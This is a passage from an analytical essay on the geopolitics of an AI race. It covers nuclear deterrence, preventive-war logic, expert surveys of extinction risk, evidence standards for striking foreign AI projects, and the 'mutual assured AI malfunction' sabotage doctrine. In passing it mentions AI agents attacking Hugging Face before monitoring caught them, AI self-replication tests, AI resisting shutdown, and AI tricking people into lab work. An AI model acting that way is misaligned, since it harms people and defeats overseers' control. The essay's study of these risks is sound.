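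The illustration assumes that the follower stays six months behind. The follower might close the gap by stealing a model, distilling it or learning from published research, and open-weight models already trail the best closed ones by only a few months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research and concludes that improvements spreading between organisations can make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. In that case an acceleration would speed up the followers too, and a leader that cut itself off from the field might lose it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might deliberately act as a "fast follower", letting American companies reach AGI first, collecting the results by espionage and trying to put them to better use.

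Catching up would be harder if the leader kept its best models to itself. Rivals cannot distil a model that the public cannot use, and a company can benefit from using a system for its own AI research without selling it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also finds that a system can become self-amplifying before the acceleration is visible, so followers might not know how urgently they needed to catch up.

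The leader would still have to turn its software into power before the others caught up, and this may be the step most likely to fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, predicts that AI that can replace human researchers will compress decades of technological development into years or months. But a state can't use a new design for a drone swarm until it has built the factories, made the drones and trained an army to use them. Fearon notes that each of these stages involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Mueller assumes that major economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb AGI after it arrived. If he is right, and the American lead over China is the six to 12 months that Amodei estimates, China would have AGI long before the United States had finished putting its own to military use.

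Cyber attacks are an exception because they require almost no manufacturing. Cunningham and colleagues expect an early acceleration to be strongest in work that a computer can check automatically, such as software and mathematics, and weaker in messier fields. A leading state might therefore be able to break into almost any foreign network even if its army were no better than before. That would be a serious advantage, but the victims could still retaliate with military force.

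### Whether a nuclear arsenal still deters

Fearon objects to the last step of the threat model. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear state can destroy them even while it is losing on the battlefield, so a rival with better drones or a larger economy still could not conquer it safely. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

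To escape this, the leader would need to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same moment, and thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The target could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and choose its moves at random. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that arrive by other means. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and a desperate state could try to smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities.

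Like Fearon, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes an AI race, but it is less confident about deterrence. It argues that fast autonomous weapons might disable nuclear weapons and their command systems, and that AI-based intelligence might reveal where warheads, missiles and submarines are. It also warns that military decisions made by AI or with its help could make a major war more likely.

A formula for a nuclear standoff, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), helps to show how much a weaker deterrent would matter. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the cost of acting at all. A strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

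(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π.

With illustrative values of 1 for *I* and 100 for *D*, the prize would have to be worth more than 910 if the strike has a 10 per cent chance of success. The threshold falls to 102 at 50 per cent and to about 12 at 90 per cent. AI could therefore make a first strike much more tempting without making it certain to succeed. But a leader would also have to know π, and Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could estimate it reliably for an attack that nobody can test.

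*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that deterrence fails in a race for AGI. It assumes that the winner will dominate the loser completely and that the loser will have no credible second strike. Fearon disputes this.

Fearon's argument is strongest for states with large, well-hidden arsenals. A few dozen warheads are easier to find than several hundred, and non-nuclear countries have no such protection. He also accepts that nuclear weapons deter only over interests a state values highly, so a state with better AI might still seize marginal territory from a nuclear rival. He concedes that his argument would fail against an AI capable of targeted mind control, but he sees little point in planning against unlimited powers. If AI could do anything physics permits, he writes, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary.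 Racing to build it first would make no sense, he argues, because nobody could trust even their own government with such powers.

Fearon thinks that two of RAND's five problems, wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power, are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or pre-emptive attacks. He is more worried about small groups with weapons of mass destruction.

### Why a rival might act early

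Even a leading state with no wish to dominate others may be unable to reassure its rivals. The reason comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which examines why rational states fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so they should both prefer a bargain that reflects their strength and avoids the destruction. They may still fail to agree because they hide or exaggerate their strength, or because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon calls the second difficulty a commitment problem and uses it to explain preventive war.

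Suppose two states, a leader in AI and a follower, are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever won. Today the follower has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so fighting is worth 40 to it (50 − 10). Both states would do better with an equal split. But the leader is about to gain far better AI, which will reduce the follower's chance of winning to 5 per cent. Fighting would then be worth 85 to the leader (95 − 10), so it would concede no more than 15. The leader can promise today to keep the equal split, and may mean it, but nobody will be able to hold it to that promise later. The follower therefore attacks now, because fighting is worth 40 to it and waiting would leave it with at most 15.

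More generally, the follower has a reason to attack if

*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c*₁ + *c*₂,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are its chances of winning now and later, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two sides' costs of war as fractions of the prize. In the example, a fall of 0.45 exceeds total costs of 0.2. This is a simplified version of the theory, which leaves out anything the leader could hand over in advance as compensation.

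Rival states often grow at different speeds without fighting, because power shifts slowly enough for them to keep renegotiating. An intelligence explosion would be dangerous because a large shift in power could happen within months. If the leading state is a democracy, it would also have difficulty reassuring its rivals, because its next government may not feel bound by the current one's assurances.

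Nuclear weapons weaken this logic. If each side expected to lose as much from a war as the whole prize was worth, the right-hand side would be 2, and no change in the odds could exceed it. A surviving arsenal also makes *p*₂ matter less, because the follower could still resist after falling behind. Both sides would lose much less from sabotage by hackers than from war, so sabotage might pass the test where an invasion would not, provided it did not escalate.

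Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that in the standard models, a rising state has every reason to keep the peace while its power grows, although Germany and Japan were rising when they went to war in the Second World War. A state leading in AI that behaved as the models predict would try to seem harmless, and its rivals would know that it had reason to do so whatever it planned. Mueller warns that once the leading state had AGI, it might attack others to stop them from getting it too.

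Powell (2006) argues that the same mechanism causes fights over anything that affects future bargaining power, such as the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. Advanced chips now affect bargaining power in this way. A state that concedes on chips may have less power to resist the next demand, so it may fight harder over them than their price would suggest.

### When fear is enough

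A rival acts on its beliefs, which may be wrong. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong forum essay, applies both of Fearon's explanations to the race for ASI and finds a significant risk of war before anyone wins it. Chan and colleagues also think that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could provoke conflict. They want governments to clarify in advance how deterrence would apply during an intelligence explosion, so that escalation doesn't come as a surprise.

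Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. A disarming strike may be technically impossible, but a government that believes its enemy is months away from being able to launch one could act first. It could also disperse its missiles or let junior officers fire them if contact with the capital is lost, and either step would make an accidental war more likely.

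Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, disagree about whether a faster race to AGI would be more dangerous (Kreps and colleagues). Kreps thinks the worst period is before AGI, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness, but states that fear being overtaken have good reasons to keep their progress secret.

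Another RAND study, which Clark summarises in *Import AI 473*, advises the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will unfold. Waiting is dangerous if the leading state really is about to become unstoppable, but so is striking if that fear is mistaken. In the 1960s the United States decided against crippling China's nuclear programme, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The bomb gave China protection against attack, but not the power to dictate to the United States.

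## How experts rate the risks, and how much proof coercion needs

A government deciding whether to wait or strike would want to know how likely the catastrophe is. There are no past cases to estimate this from, so it has to rely on the judgement of people who study AI. Several groups have tried to collect that judgement systematically.

### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys. It writes to researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, and in 2023 it received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. One version of the question asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent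 and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the question. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The figures here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses. About 10 per cent of the recipients replied, and 1,580 of those who replied qualified. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a figure of at least 10 per cent,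 and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

Such numbers cover both human extinction and a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, though people often quote them as the chance that AI will kill everyone. This version of the question also puts no time limit on either outcome.

AI Impacts also asked researchers how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, ranked highest, with 83 per cent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Roughly 70 per cent said the same about dangerous groups obtaining tools such as engineered viruses, and 46 per cent about powerful AI with badly set goals. More researchers were therefore worried about misuse than about loss of control. A smaller poll from October 2026 had a similar result. Most of the 103 researchers who answered it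 thought the main risks came from how people would use AI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Concern can reflect both how likely and how severe a scenario seems, so these answers don't measure probability alone.

Few surveys ask about one state dominating the rest. A study by MIT researchers comes closest, with a category called power centralisation. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks anonymously over three rounds. The experts could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 23.5 per cent of the panel put power centralisation among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 per cent. The experts thought 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The study defined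 a catastrophe as a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The financial threshold, equal to the cost of ten NotPetya attacks, is far below what Bostrom had in mind.

The Forecasting Research Institute set a much higher bar for catastrophe when it surveyed its regular panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as an event, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI is still merely a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. IDM notes that an earlier tournament by the same institute put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent.

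The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, synthesizes existing research. According to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of its writers or of the governments that supported it. A state therefore could not cite it as an agreed international finding that another state's project was dangerous.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's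 human extinction warning*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates, including about 50 per cent, with no date, from Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Risk estimates that cover different periods and conditions can't sensibly be averaged. Hinton accepts 10 per cent within a decade as a reasonable guess, but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*.

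### How far to trust the numbers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. If many others declined for the same reason, the survey's results would be too pessimistic.

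Grace answers this criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, and only about 10 per cent of respondents described the social effects of very advanced AI as a particular interest. Most usefully, the median answer was also 5 per cent among people who said they had given the subject little or no thought, and who had no obvious reason to seek out the survey. This makes it unlikely that a few worried enthusiasts produced the result.

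Self-selection can make a large difference in other settings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median answer before an event on AI risk at Harvard was around 50 per cent. Palisade Research has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading companies, several of whom discuss extinction openly. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade calls this sample unrepresentative because it approached people through its own contacts.

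Even a representative sample of researchers can be wrong. In the latest AI Impacts survey, respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The answers are 56 years apart, though the two questions describe nearly the same future. Expertise in machine learning also gives these researchers no special knowledge of epidemics, nuclear strategy or how governments behave in a crisis.

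Experts also disagree widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers from December 2024 were 1 per cent or lower and a quarter were 25 per cent or higher. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That is fair about the size of the risk, but most respondents agree that the risk is too large to ignore.

When asked an open-ended question, only 3 per cent of respondents in a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern, according to Portfolio. This is consistent with the other figures, because a person can believe in a 10 per cent chance of disaster and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes. Grace reports a response rate of only 4 per cent for what appears to be the same survey.

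The forecasts also include guesses about policy. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The case for enforcement depends on how large the risk would be if no government acted, so their answers understate it. Grace recommends treating such forecasts as rough estimates that call for more dedicated analysis.

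### What the sceptics say

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the fullest sceptical case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and expect it to change society over decades, because organisations have to find uses for an invention, redesign their work around it and satisfy regulators, especially where mistakes can kill. They therefore expect a long delay between a jump in a model's ability and any resulting power over the world. They also argue that safety doesn't depend on giving the system perfect goals, since engineers can restrict its access, monitor it and build in ways to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm whatever its source. They warn that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned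 out to be a normal technology.

Their argument about slow adoption works best for hospitals and factories. It works less well for research inside AI companies, because they can adopt their own tools at once, and for agents that break into other people's computers, because nobody has to adopt them first. However, OpenAI's finding that ordinary monitoring would have caught its agents before they attacked Hugging Face fits their view of control fairly well.

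Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models reason unreliably and that making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. If he is right, the dangers that depend on ASI are further away than the companies claim. OpenAI's release of a large collection of mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 makes it harder to dismiss the technology's abilities, though skill in mathematics does not guarantee reliability elsewhere. Despite his doubts, Marcus called in 2023 for an international agency for AI, partly because he thinks unreliable systems are dangerous when millions of people depend on them.

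In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of doom are too vague to test. In the same article, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compares building a deadly virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much cleverer AI could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Soares suggests that it could use an automated laboratory.

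Researchers can't test human extinction directly, but they can test the steps that could lead to it, as Palisade Research did with self-replication. Khlaaf's demand is reasonable for steps that nobody has demonstrated, such as surviving a determined attempt at shutdown. It is more pressing when a government wants to use the claim to justify force.

Other critics distrust the people giving the warnings. In Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*, Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah describes a suspicion among some political and technology leaders that the top companies want rules that entrench their dominance or turn safety into marketing. Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies "is not a marketing stunt". Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in her interview with Palisade, invites viewers to be suspicious because the company pays her. The survey evidence helps answer this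 suspicion, because it shows concern even though AI Impacts thinks employees of the leading companies are under-represented in its sample. Irving says that the companies exaggerate how far they are trapped in a race, and that they could simply stop.

Describing an issue as a security threat can itself be dangerous. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival and so winning acceptance for measures outside normal politics. A government that describes a foreign data centre this way can keep its evidence secret and call the crisis too urgent for debate. American officials never published their evidence for the June order against Anthropic, which suggests how easily this could happen. Some threats to survival are real, but a government that claims to have found one should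 have to show its evidence to people who doubt it.

### Three standards of evidence

The existing evidence is ample for deciding whether to worry, which I take to include funding research and watching for signs of trouble.

Even if the researchers in the AI Impacts sample are ten times too pessimistic, the subject deserves serious attention. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which hundreds of scientists and executives signed in 2023, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", but it did not mention coercion.

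A government that regulates its own companies needs more than this, because rules cost money and delay useful products. It should name the conduct that creates the danger and give some reason to think a rule would help. IDM notes that many risk management frameworks treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", which would normally trigger compulsory precautions. The MIT panel thought that cost-effective precautions would lower all 24 risks, although five would stay above 10 per cent. This evidence supports domestic rules but does not settle how strict they should be. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster, 34 per cent if it developed more slowly, and 29 per cent if it continued at the current pace.

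To coerce another country, a government needs evidence about a particular project and about what coercion would do to it. Surveys don't provide this evidence, because a researcher who puts the risk from AI at 10 per cent has not said which data centre it comes from, or whether destroying that data centre would make anyone safer. The people who would suffer under sanctions or bombing also have no vote in the country that imposes them, so they cannot correct its mistakes. Scher and colleagues call a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and conclude that the world needs an enforced halt. Many people could agree that the risk is unacceptable and still ask how far enforcement would reduce it.

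### Weighing a strike against a war

The fifth premise of the argument for enforcement was that the fall in the chance of catastrophe, *p* − *q*, times its harm, *H*, must exceed the cost of coercion. For a strike, it helps to count the harm in lives and to separate the risk of war from the other costs. Let *w* be the extra chance of war that coercion creates, *W* the number of people the war would kill, and *K* all the other costs, converted into lives. Coercion passes an expected-harm test only if

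(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *w* × *W* + *K*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, and that a strike carries a 5 per cent chance of a war killing 100 million but does no other harm. The expected loss from war is 5 million lives, or 0.0625 per cent of 8 billion, so the strike saves lives in expectation only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.0625 percentage points. If the war would kill 2 billion people instead, the expected loss is 100 million lives and the strike has to lower the chance by more than 1.25 points.

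The case for a strike depends on how much it reduces the danger, and that reduction may be far smaller than the danger that prompted it. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, and its owner uses the same methods to rebuild it two years after a strike. The chance is then 10 per cent again, and the attackers have gained little except time. If researchers used the two years to bring the risk down to 9 per cent, the gain would be one percentage point, which is enough to justify risking the smaller war but not the larger one. If another country finished the work first, or the owner rebuilt in secret with fewer precautions, the strike could increase the danger.

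The table shows the share of the original danger that coercion would have to remove permanently, assuming the same 5 per cent chance of war.

| Chance of extinction without coercion | If the war would kill 100 million | If the war would kill 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 12.5% |
| 2% | 3.1% | 62.5% |
| 1% | 6.3% | Impossible |
| 0.1% | 62.5% | Impossible |

The disagreement among researchers therefore matters a great deal for decisions about coercion. To justify a strike that risks the larger war, coercion would have to remove 62.5 per cent of the danger if the chance of extinction is 2 per cent, but about 7 per cent of it if the chance is 17 per cent. A reader commenting on Hanania's article argues that these two estimates call for very similar policies, which is plausible for research and domestic rules.

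The Forecasting Research Institute defines a catastrophe as killing at least 800 million people. That minimum is a tenth of the number in the example, so the required reductions in risk are ten times as large, at 0.625 percentage points for the smaller war and 12.5 for the larger. The median expert's estimates of the risk under rapid and slow AI progress differ by 8 points. On this rough comparison, a coalition that could slow AI progress from the rapid scenario to the slow one might be justified in risking the smaller war but not the larger. Even this favors coercion too much, because the institute did not ask experts what force would achieve, and a single strike would be very unlikely to slow AI everywhere for the rest of the century.

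### Very small chances of very large harm

A reduction of 0.0625 percentage points is a change of one in 1,600. Nobody can measure the risk from AI that finely, and estimates of it differ by tens of percentage points. A government could easily persuade itself that a strike would reduce the risk by such a small amount.

Counting future generations makes the problem worse. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom used a figure of 10¹⁶ future lives that extinction might prevent. With that value for *H*, a strike that risked the larger war would need to lower the chance of extinction by only one in 100 million, so almost any attack would pass. But a nuclear war might also end civilisation, and the same future lives would then count against the strike. The answer would depend on which of these two tiny probabilities was larger, which nobody knows.

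Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that any theory on which we shouldn't chase tiny chances of vast gains must have other consequences that are hard to accept, such as having to pass up an enormous benefit to avoid a very slight extra risk.

A strike has to be justified by how much it would reduce the probability of catastrophe. That reduction is *p* − *q*, where *p* is the probability without a strike and *q* is the probability with one, and it can be tiny even when *p* is large. People who fear AI can fairly say that a *p* of 10 per cent is not tiny, but that alone doesn't justify a strike. A cautious government would ignore any estimated reduction that disappeared, or became an increase, under slightly different assumptions about how the other side would respond.

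### False alarms

The attackers also have to pick the right target. Suppose intelligence agencies are watching 1,000 suspected projects, of which ten are dangerous. The agencies correctly flag 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest, which gives nine dangerous projects and 99 harmless ones. Only about 8 per cent of the flagged projects are therefore dangerous, even though the agencies judge 90 per cent of all the projects correctly.

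A government that struck every flagged project would attack 12 targets, on average, for each dangerous one. If each strike carried an independent 5 per cent chance of war, 12 strikes would carry about a 46 per cent chance of at least one war.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent. If a second agency with the same accuracy examined a flagged project and also found it dangerous, the probability that the project is dangerous would rise from 8 to 45 per cent. A third such finding would raise it to 88 per cent. If the second agency only repeats what the first one told it, the probability stays at 8 per cent.

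The result also depends on how common dangerous projects are. If half the suspects were dangerous, a flag would be right 90 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky would say that every serious attempt at superintelligence is dangerous, so in his view the agencies only have to establish what a project is trying to build. That is still difficult, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre but cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions.

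Governments may have to make these judgements in a hurry. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. Frightened officials are likely to assume that dangerous projects are common, and so to read unclear evidence as a sign of one.

The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows the danger of acting on mistaken intelligence. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded the following March and found no stockpiles. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

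Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden weapons work from inspectors, so analysts had good reason to start with strong suspicions. But they treated ambiguous evidence as confirmation. The CIA believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges, while experts at the US Department of Energy thought, correctly, that the tubes were for artillery rockets. Advanced chips are at least as ambiguous as the tubes were. Claims about mobile laboratories for biological weapons rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted inventing them. Many reports repeated his story, and each repetition looked like further evidence.

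UN inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November 2002, provided an independent check. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

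## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to attack foreign AI projects that frighten them, and present this threat as a possible source of peace. If every great power can wreck every other's bid for superintelligence, none has much reason to make one. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), echoing the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that many people credit with preventing nuclear war. Governments would have to judge the evidence about a rival's project before attacking it, and may have less time than American officials had with the evidence about Iraq, which they debated for months and still got wrong.

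### How the standoff is meant to work

The United States and China are the main parties, though the same reasoning applies to any two rivals. Each spies on the other's AI projects and prepares ways to disrupt them. If China learns that an American company is close to superintelligence, it has a reason to interfere before the project leads to either an AI that escapes human control or a dominant United States.

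The trigger for an attack is a project that could upset the balance of power, and ordinary AI work should not provoke one. The clearest example of such a project is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from research in which AI merely assists people.

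An attacker would start by spying on the project to find out what it was doing, and might then hack it to corrupt a training run. If the work continued, the attacker could openly disable a data centre's computers or power supply, then bomb the building, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adds the assassination of leading researchers, small nuclear strikes on AI facilities, and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse could wreck electronics across the United States. Delaney considers the more violent methods much less likely.

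Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to stay stable on its own. States would have to tell one another which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond. They would build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and leave them unfortified. They would also need inspections or other checks, so that nobody destroyed a data centre used only to answer customers' questions. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the arrangement would last some years, until states could replace it with one that was easier to verify.

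### A forecast and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* forecasts that states will sabotage one another's AI projects and recommends that they preserve the conditions for doing so. These are separate claims, since a person can expect the sabotage and think it a disaster. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper blurs them, and a defender of MAIM who replied beneath their article agreed that the paper could have been clearer.

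A game-theory model gives some support to the forecast but little to the hope of stability. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoners' dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies would grow fastest if both cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other, so both do. This outcome is an equilibrium only in the sense that neither side would gain by changing course alone. The rivalry becomes worse when the model allows for wonder weapons, repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes.

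To judge the recommendation, Delaney compares three outcomes: sabotage leads to a nuclear war, sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead. The slowdown gives researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Delaney describes the comparison in words, but it can be put as an inequality. Sabotage is the better course if

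*e* × *N* + (1 − *e*) × *a*₁ × *S* > *a*₀ × *U*.

Here *e* is the chance that sabotage ends in nuclear war, and *N* is the value of the world after such a war. *a*₁ is the chance of solving alignment with the extra time, and *a*₀ is the chance without it. *S* is the value of a future that the two countries share, and *U* is the value of one that the United States dominates.

Suppose *S* and *U* are both 100 and *N* is 20. Someone who thinks the slowdown would raise the chance of solving alignment from 70 to 80 per cent should accept sabotage only if the risk of nuclear war is below about 17 per cent. If the slowdown would raise it from 20 to 60 per cent, sabotage is better unless war is certain. An American who valued the shared future at 80 instead of 100 would reject sabotage in the first case even if it could never cause a war. These values are invented, but they show why people who agree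 about how states are likely to behave can want opposite policies.

Delaney says that Americans who want MAIM should put data centres in remote places and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China can observe the work and interfere without missiles; those who would rather race should fortify the data centres, spread training over many sites and threaten severe retaliation.

### Delaney's three premises

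Delaney reduces the forecast to three claims and puts a probability on each.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects a US superintelligence to disempower it almost totally | 70% |
| If so, China acts to prevent it | 60% |
| If both hold, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

The probabilities of the three premises multiply to about 25 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252). The result would pass 50 per cent if each premise were about 80 per cent likely.

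He uses "disempowerment" to mean that the Communist Party loses power or that China stops being a great power. China would probably notice an American lead, because its intelligence services are capable and American companies guard their work poorly. But influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that language models will ever lead to superintelligence. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, published in early 2026, cites reports that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If they still think so when the danger arrives, the first premise fails.

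The second premise rests on the commitment problem that Fearon identified, since nothing would hold the United States to its promises once it had won. One remedy Delaney considers is to build American AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block any attempt to make a model without this rule, but he doubts that the United States would constrain itself so tightly. China might still hold back because it feared retaliation, or because it expected to catch up by stealing the model.

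On the third premise, Delaney thinks the American public cares little about dominating the world and would care a great deal about avoiding a nuclear war. Backing down would be easier if China offered to limit its own AI too, and a president could describe the retreat as a safety policy. But hawks might call it surrender, and China has issued so many "final warnings" that Americans might take this one for a bluff.

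"Acts" means that Chinese attacks delay American AI development by at least six months, so a failed hack or one that causes a three-week delay does not count. The 60 per cent figure therefore reflects both China's willingness to attack and its ability to cause such a long delay.

Under this definition, the 25 per cent total is the chance that the standoff slows AI development by six months or more and the United States then gives way. Delaney describes it as the chance of the delay alone, but the first two premises are enough to guarantee the delay, and the product of their probabilities is 42 per cent. The definition also leaves out the best case for MAIM, in which the threat works so well that China never has to attack. Delaney recognises elsewhere that the United States might decide not to race if it expected sabotage.

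Delaney treats the premises as largely independent, though he does not strictly need to. His second figure assumes that the first premise holds, and his third assumes that both do, so multiplying the three gives the right answer even if the premises are closely linked. These conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, however. He notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

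Suppose China is equally likely to face a cautious American president, who would back down 90 per cent of the time, or a defiant one, who would back down 30 per cent of the time. The average is Delaney's 60 per cent. Suppose also that China can tell which president it faces, and attacks 90 per cent of the time under the cautious one and 30 per cent of the time under the defiant one, which also averages 60 per cent. Most attacks then happen under the cautious president, so the United States backs down after 75 per cent of them, and the total rises from 25 to about 32 per cent.

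The link could also lower the total, because the attacks most likely to delay the United States by six months are the violent ones, which are also the most likely to make it fight. If the chance of backing down after such an attack were only 30 per cent, the total would fall to about 13 per cent. If all three figures were stand-alone probabilities and nothing were known about how the events were linked, the total could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent.

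### Seeing the danger in time

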